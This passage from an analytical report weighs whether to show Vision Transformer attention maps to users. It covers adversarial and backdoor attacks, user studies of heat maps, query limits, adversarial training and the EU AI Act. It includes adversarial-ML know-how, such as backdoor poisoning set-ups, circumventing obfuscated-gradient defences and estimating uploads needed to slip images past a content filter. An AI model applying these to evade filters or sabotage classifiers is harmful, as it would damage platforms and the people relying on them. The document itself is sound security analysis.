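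The attention maps in the Protego paper only illustrate how attacks change what the model attends to, and the detector doesn't use them. Protego also needs attacked images for training, and Wu and colleagues say it doesn't transfer well between models. Its results show that a ViT's internal state contains signs of an attack, but not that attention maps do.

Su and Luo detect attacks with their class-specific maps, using the ratio of the evidence for a class to the evidence against it. The method requires no retraining, but it doesn't work with ordinary attention maps because they have no negative values.

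The clearest case of a system acting on an attention map is a defence against backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) added 600 poisoned images to ImageNet's training data, about 0.05% of the total. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel square that wasn't visible in any training image.

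The defence multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of the predicted class's score, combines the layers as in attention rollout, and finds the brightest point on the resulting map. It then covers that point with a black square and classifies the image again. If a trigger caused the prediction, the square should cover that trigger. On a clean photograph, the square covers less than 2% of the image and usually does little harm to the classification.

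The table shows how often the trigger worked and how often the model classified ordinary photographs correctly, as percentages averaged over ten pairs of classes.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| CaiT | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
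| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |

A square placed at random would rarely cover such a small trigger, so the map must have highlighted the trigger in most of the images where the defence worked on ViT-Base. The same approach hardly helped on the convolutional networks, where Grad-CAM and a similar method usually highlighted something else. However, the defender has to know roughly how big the trigger is, and the defence lowered accuracy on CaiT by 11 points. Also covering the brightest region during training improved both results on ViT-Base.

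An attacker can also make the map misleading. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* and Zheng and colleagues fooled ViTs with images whose maps looked normal or seemed to justify the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) drew high attention away from the real site of an attack. A normal-looking map is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe. As with the altered CT scans, these results don't show that seeing a map helps an attacker.

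### Helping people judge a model

Developers can use attention maps in private, and defences can use them without showing them to anyone. Displaying a map to users is justified only if it helps them, for example to notice when the model is wrong.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 950 online participants. The studies used four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM on a convolutional network that identifies birds. Few people can recognise 200 species of bird, and the researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

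In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. When the explanation was a Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps evidently did little to help them tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, but nobody did the task without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced trust came from the map.

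In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. When the model's top prediction was correct, participants chose the right bird 71.2% of the time. When the model was wrong, which is when a user most needs help, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Participants still liked having explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. A company might therefore please its customers with maps that don't help them catch errors.

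*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to grade vague qualities on fine scales, which produces unreliable answers. The criticism is mainly about explanations that compare an image with stored examples, and it matters less for the task of choosing between four maps, where each answer is right or wrong.

Maps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether maps could teach people how a model behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers on seven new images without seeing any maps. While studying, some participants also saw an explanation map, and others saw none. A third group saw a fake map that highlighted visually striking areas and was unrelated to the model. The attack experiments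 had no such fake map for comparison.

The 1,150 participants worked on three problems. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it confused two species of fox, and participants had to work out when it did so. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation, combined over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

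| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the biased model's answers. After five examples, people who had seen the maps were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who had seen no maps. The fake map didn't help at all, so the benefit came from real information about the model.

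That is good news for an auditor looking for a simple bias. These participants were unfamiliar with the model, yet they learned what it relied on from a handful of region maps. An attacker could also learn this from the maps, and would then know to change the background. However, the bias here was unusually simple because the researchers had created it on purpose.

Users have a substitute for published maps, just as attackers do. Anyone who can query the model for scores can make an occlusion map by covering parts of the image, and these maps gave participants nearly two-thirds of the improvement that Grad-CAM did. A user who can send enough queries would therefore lose only part of the benefit if a company stopped showing maps.

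None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted in both species, a person still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour determined the model's answer. An attacker with a region map faces a similar problem.

They also found that maps with better scores in deletion tests weren't more useful to people, so a company can't rely on those scores alone to choose which map to show its users.

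Unlike these participants, a radiologist knows what a disease looks like, and may want the map to show where the model found it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seven heat-map methods could do this on convolutional networks. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, on a set of chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree.

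Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its regions overlapped with the reference outlines 26.6% less, on average, than the second group of radiologists' regions did. Its brightest point fell inside the right region 29.4% less often than the point those radiologists chose. The results varied widely by condition. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which can be small, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

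A high diagnostic score didn't guarantee a good map. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. The maps tended to be better when the network was more confident, so they were less reliable in the doubtful cases where a doctor might look at them most closely.

As Saporta and colleagues point out, a poor match could come from the map or from the model. If a network recognises a pacemaker patient by something else in the X-ray, an accurate map will highlight that and miss the pacemaker. That map would fail the test, even though it shows what DeGrave and colleagues wanted their maps to reveal. A map that would mislead a doctor looking for a lesion can therefore help a developer looking for shortcuts.

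Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported the findings of Saporta's study as a warning against relying on heat maps in the clinic. Arun and colleagues had earlier tested eight heat-map methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. They also concluded that such maps need more scrutiny before doctors use them, according to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. Saporta's study, like HIVE and the experiments by Colin and colleagues, didn't include a ViT's attention map. It also compared outlines rather than diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether radiologists make fewer mistakes when they see a heat map.

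## Choosing what to show, and to whom

Displaying an attention map probably helps an outside attacker somewhat, and it helps some users some of the time. The evidence for both effects comes mostly from other kinds of models and maps, so a company with a private ViT has to decide what to show without knowing how large either effect is. Besides switching the map on or off, the company can choose how detailed it is, when it appears and who gets it.

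### The case for showing less

One view is that any detail about a model may make an attack easier, so a company should release only what its users need. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends something close to this. One of its 37 security controls is to reduce a model's output "to the maximum, or by profile making the request", so different users can get different amounts. Its example is a classifier that gives users the predicted class but not its probability. Another control is to limit what developers publish about the model itself, for instance by not making it open source. *Principles for the security of machine learning*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly includes "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", both for deploying a model and for retiring it.

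The best argument for this position is that a company can release a map later but can't take one back. Nobody appears to have trained a surrogate to reproduce a target's attention maps. If someone showed that this works well, every map a service had already returned would become training data for an attacker.

ENISA doesn't claim that secrecy offers much protection, however. It notes for both controls that in many cases "minimal information is sufficient to mount attacks", and adds that an attacker can sometimes make up for missing information with more queries. It also concedes that researchers had not validated such controls in depth.

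ENISA also wants developers to build explainable models, even if that means simplifying them, but warns that decisions that are easier to understand may be easier to attack. Developers can follow this advice and still show outsiders less. ENISA calls a model explainable if a person such as a developer or auditor can understand its decision and then explain it to a user, so the user doesn't have to receive the developer's heat map.

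Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) are more reserved in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and make no recommendation about how much risk an organisation should accept. They point out that preventing attackers from copying a model can also prevent later attacks that need its weights. But they warn that the usual precautions, such as limiting queries or looking for suspicious ones, "can be circumvented by motivated and well-resourced attackers".

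A company that follows this advice should first withhold signed gradients, which help attackers far more than the attention map does. Detailed confidence scores should probably be next, because an attacker who has them can cover the patches one at a time and make an importance map with about 200 queries. The attacker can easily use that map in place of a hidden attention map.

### The case against relying on secrecy

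The opposing position comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. Engineers still follow this principle because designs leak and are hard to replace, while a key is short and easy to change.

By cryptographic standards, hiding an attention map provides very little security. Cryptographers often measure security in bits, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A modern key might provide 128 bits. At the high end, the region maps in the experiments cut an attacker's queries by a factor of three, so hiding one would provide $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

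Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a company with a ViT should test it against attackers who have the attention map, and preferably the weights too. If the model fails that test, hiding the map doesn't make it secure. But Kerckhoffs didn't argue for publishing everything, and a bank can use a published cipher while keeping the plan of its network private.

The comparison with ciphers is also limited because a ViT has no key. Its weights are the closest equivalent, but replacing them means retraining the model, and transfer attacks can succeed without access to them. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography. When the underlying system is weak, making attacks slightly harder can still be worthwhile.

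*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), is a more direct warning about defences that stop an attacker from getting a useful gradient but leave the model's mistakes in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to work out how to change the image. The attacker can get round this by rounding as usual when running the image through the model, but treating the rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the paper's main new technique.

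Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recent defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Tramèr and colleagues later designed attacks for 13 more defences and got past all of them.

These results show that a company shouldn't claim its model is robust just because one kind of attack fails without certain information, but they don't show that hiding a map is useless. Athalye's attackers had the whole model and could rewrite the step that obstructed their attack. An outsider who sees only outputs can't do that, and needs more queries when information is missing, though perhaps only a few more.

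Both positions therefore allow a company to withhold a map, as long as it doesn't rely on withholding it for protection. They differ more over who should have to justify the choice. On the evidence so far, a company needs a strong reason to show signed gradients but not to show a region map.

### Ways of limiting a map

The best restrictions remove something that attackers need and ordinary users don't. For example, leaving out the signs of a gradient removed nearly all of the attacker's advantage at 1,000 queries in Quan's experiment, and a person looking at a heat map would rarely miss them. Region maps have no signs to remove. Both the user and the attacker want to know which areas are brightest, so making the map worse for one usually makes it worse for the other.

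**Coarser maps.** In our earlier example, the 20 brightest patches held 30% of the gradient's squared length, which gave a 2.9-fold saving. Suppose the service merges the patches into a 7 by 7 grid, with four patches in each cell, and the attacker picks the five brightest cells. If these cells contain 12 of the 20 brightest patches, and all the patches outside those 20 share the remaining 70% evenly, the five cells hold about 21% and the saving falls only to 2.1-fold. Users would still see that a model relies on the snow behind a husky, but could easily miss that it relies on a small printed marker on an X-ray. Grad-CAM already did badly on lung lesions, which can be small.

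**Added noise.** Random noise can hide which patches are brightest, but an attacker who can request the map repeatedly can average the noise away. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging 25 maps reduces it to a fifth. The service could always return the same noisy map for the same image, but the attacker could then get a new map by slightly changing a few pixels. In one model-copying study that Oksuz and colleagues review, simple changes to Grad-CAM or LIME explanations altered the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. That attack had a different goal, but the result gives little reason to expect much from light noise.

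Differential privacy is a stricter way of adding noise. A procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P(\mathcal{M}(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal{M}(D')\in S)$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one patient's X-ray can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This protects the patient, but the model's weak spots may remain just as easy to find. Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that differential privacy offers no guarantee against model copying, because it protects the training data and not the model. ENISA warns that it can also greatly reduce a model's performance.

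Researchers can also apply the idea to the explanation. DAIS's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, a summary of military research by IBM and UCLA, describes a defence that uses differential privacy to limit how much an explanation helps an attacker estimate the gradient. It reports that the explanations stay faithful to the model, but gives no figures for the protection or the faithfulness. A region map is already a poor estimate of the gradient, so this defence makes more sense for a service that has to return a more detailed explanation.

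**Fixed examples.** A company can publish maps for a set of its own images and none for images that users submit. An attacker then gets no map of the image they want to alter and can't follow how attention changes during an attack. Users can still learn about a simple bias in the model, as people did from five examples in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. But they can't check a decision about their own picture, and the company might choose examples that make the model look good. An outside body could choose the images. Fixed examples also don't hide from attackers a weakness that affects many images, such as a reliance on hospital markers.

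Delaying the release of each attention map slows an attacker who needs a new map after every change to the image. With a one-day delay, a 50-round attack takes 50 days, while an attack that needs only one map is held up by a single day. A developer looking for faults can usually wait a day for a map, but a radiologist with a patient's scan on the screen can't.

**Query limits.** The effect of a limit depends on where the company sets it. In our earlier example, an attack needs 1,000 queries with a map and 2,940 without. A limit of 500 would stop both versions, a limit of 2,000 would stop only the one without a map, and a limit of 5,000 would stop neither. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a company that wants to stop them would have to set a limit in the hundreds. A hospital department that submits 300 scans a day would reach a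 limit of 500 on the second day, while an attacker might get around it by opening more accounts.

A company could limit the number of maps but not the number of predictions. This would restrict users with many images less, but it would do nothing to stop an attacker who needs only one map and many predictions.

### Access for auditors

Some people, such as auditors, need much more than a heat map. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss serious faults. With access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it slightly to bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material such as documentation, training data and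 the results of the company's own tests.

An attention map provides very little of this. An auditor with the weights can make maps from every layer, run deletion tests, and compare the attention map with the gradient. They could also measure $r$, the share of the gradient's squared length in the brightest patches, to estimate how much the public map would help an attacker.

Separate access fits ENISA's advice to vary the output by user and to give each person only the access their role requires. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks, including controlled interfaces, secure rooms on the company's premises, and legal agreements. These cost money, and each extra person with access could cause a leak.

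The bigger drawback is that the public has to trust the auditor, which may be hard if the company chooses and pays the auditor. DeGrave and colleagues found the faults in COVID-19 classifiers without anyone's permission because they could train similar models on public data. Outsiders can't do this for a model trained on private images, so a rule that gives access only to approved auditors may exclude the people most likely to embarrass the company.

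### Making the model harder to fool

A company could also keep publishing the map unchanged and make the model harder to fool. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the model during training and teach it the correct answers for them. If the model resists attackers who know everything about it, outsiders gain less from the map.

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared several models adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For attacks with a 16-by-16-pixel adversarial patch, it also gives the results for ordinary training. XCiT-S is a transformer with some convolutions, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers.

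| Model | No attack | Faint changes, 4/255 | Adversarial patch | Adversarial patch, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 21.9 | – |

These attackers had the full model, so the gains in the last two columns don't depend on secrecy. Adversarial training raised DeiT-S's accuracy against an adversarial patch from 0% to 21.4%, a far larger change than attention made in any of the patch experiments. Faint changes still fooled the model on almost half the photographs it would otherwise have classified correctly.

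Adversarial training lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on ordinary photographs by roughly 14 percentage points, from about 80%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the company would make about 1,400 extra mistakes for a better chance of stopping that one. This isn't worthwhile for most services, but it might be if attacks are common or a single success does great harm. The drop in accuracy may also be smaller on an easier task than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

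Adversarial training seems to improve the attention maps too. Croce and Hein plotted the class token's attention in the last layer of DeiT-S, one map per head. After ordinary training, most of the maps had a few scattered bright spots and looked much alike. After adversarial training, the heads picked out different objects or parts of objects. Croce and Hein showed this with a few photographs but didn't measure it.

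A map that looks better may still be a poor guide to what the model uses, as CanopyFormer's map was. Vassilev and colleagues say adversarially trained models have more semantic meaning than standard ones, but they also list a trade-off between explainability and robustness. It is still unknown whether the clearer maps are also more faithful.

There is a further complication for anyone who wants to publish them. On the models with ordinary training, the best places for an adversarial patch had little to do with the object. After adversarial training, attacks worked best on features typical of the class, such as parts of the animal in the picture. Knowing where to attack therefore matters more on these models. A clear attention map could help an outsider more here than on an ordinary ViT, even though the attack as a whole is less likely to succeed. (An attacker with gradients has no need of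 it. Croce and Hein briefly tried all 365 positions in their test and then concentrated on the most promising fifth.)

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. For some images, the method proves that no change below a certain size can alter that answer. The proof holds whatever the attacker has seen, so a published attention map can't help an attacker who is limited to such changes on those images. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method covers only some images, and that it too reduces accuracy. It also takes more computation, because the model has to run many times for each image.

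### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act bears on this choice. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions, including information that helps explain the output where applicable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model err.

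Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal effects on them, or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organisation that used the system must provide it, not the company that built the system.

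None of these articles requires an attention map. A map might help a deployer interpret an output under Article 13, but so might a confidence score, a list of known weaknesses or good training. Under Article 86, a heat map alone probably wouldn't be enough. For example, someone flagged by a border-control system needs to know what part the system played and why the officer acted on it, which a bright patch on a photograph doesn't explain. Article 15 doesn't require secrecy, but a provider could cite it as a reason to withhold detailed gradients from outsiders.

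Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III. These include recruitment, credit checks, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm Cobalt. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and vehicles.

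Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can make much use of the right before then.

### Three cases

The same four questions lead to different answers for a public demo, a content filter and a hospital system.

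| Question | Demo of an open model | Private content filter | Hospital heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would see the map? | Anyone | People who upload pictures, including those trying to get past the filter | Radiologists and the vendor's engineers |
| Can they query repeatedly? | Yes, on their own computers | Yes, until the platform blocks them | Staff can, patients can't |
| Are the weights public? | Yes | No, though the encoder may be | No |
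| What would the map help them do? | Learn how the model behaves | Find out what to hide or change | Judge the model's answer, with mixed success |

The demo should show the map in full, since an attacker can download the model anyway. The developer can make the demo more useful by stating which layer the map uses and how it combines the heads, and by offering the raw numbers. Query limits make sense only to control the cost of running the website. This advice changes if the demo runs a version fine-tuned on the company's private data, because visitors don't have that model.

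The case for withholding the map is strongest for the content filter. Its attackers have a motive, can try again, and may not care whether their changes are visible. Like the phishers who blurred company logos, they may only need to know where to make a change. Suppose the filter returns only "accepted" or "rejected", and covering one particular block of four patches gets a picture through. Someone who tries the 49 blocks in random order needs 25 uploads on average, or five days at five uploads a day. A good map could reduce this to one or two uploads.

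People whose pictures the filter wrongly rejects also need an answer. The platform can tell them which rule it applied and let them appeal to a person, who can see the map. But a written reason such as "rejected for the symbol in the lower left corner" reveals as much as a heat map would. One compromise is to name only the rule at first and give the location after a moderator has reviewed the appeal. This slows down an attacker who wants feedback on every attempt, but it also makes an honest user wait.

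Security is hardly a reason to hide the map from hospital radiologists, who have no motive to fool the system. The vendor should decide by testing whether the map improves diagnoses. It could have radiologists read the same scans with the real map, with a fake one and with none. If the real map doesn't help, or makes them trust the system's wrong answers, the vendor should remove it from their screens and keep it for its engineers.

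Showing patients the map of their own scan would add little risk of attack, since they can't send altered copies to the model, though a doctor's explanation would probably help them more. A map on a conference slide could still reveal a weakness that many scans share. If the model relies on a printed marker, the vendor should retrain it, because keeping the slide private would leave patients with a classifier that relies on the marker instead of the lungs.
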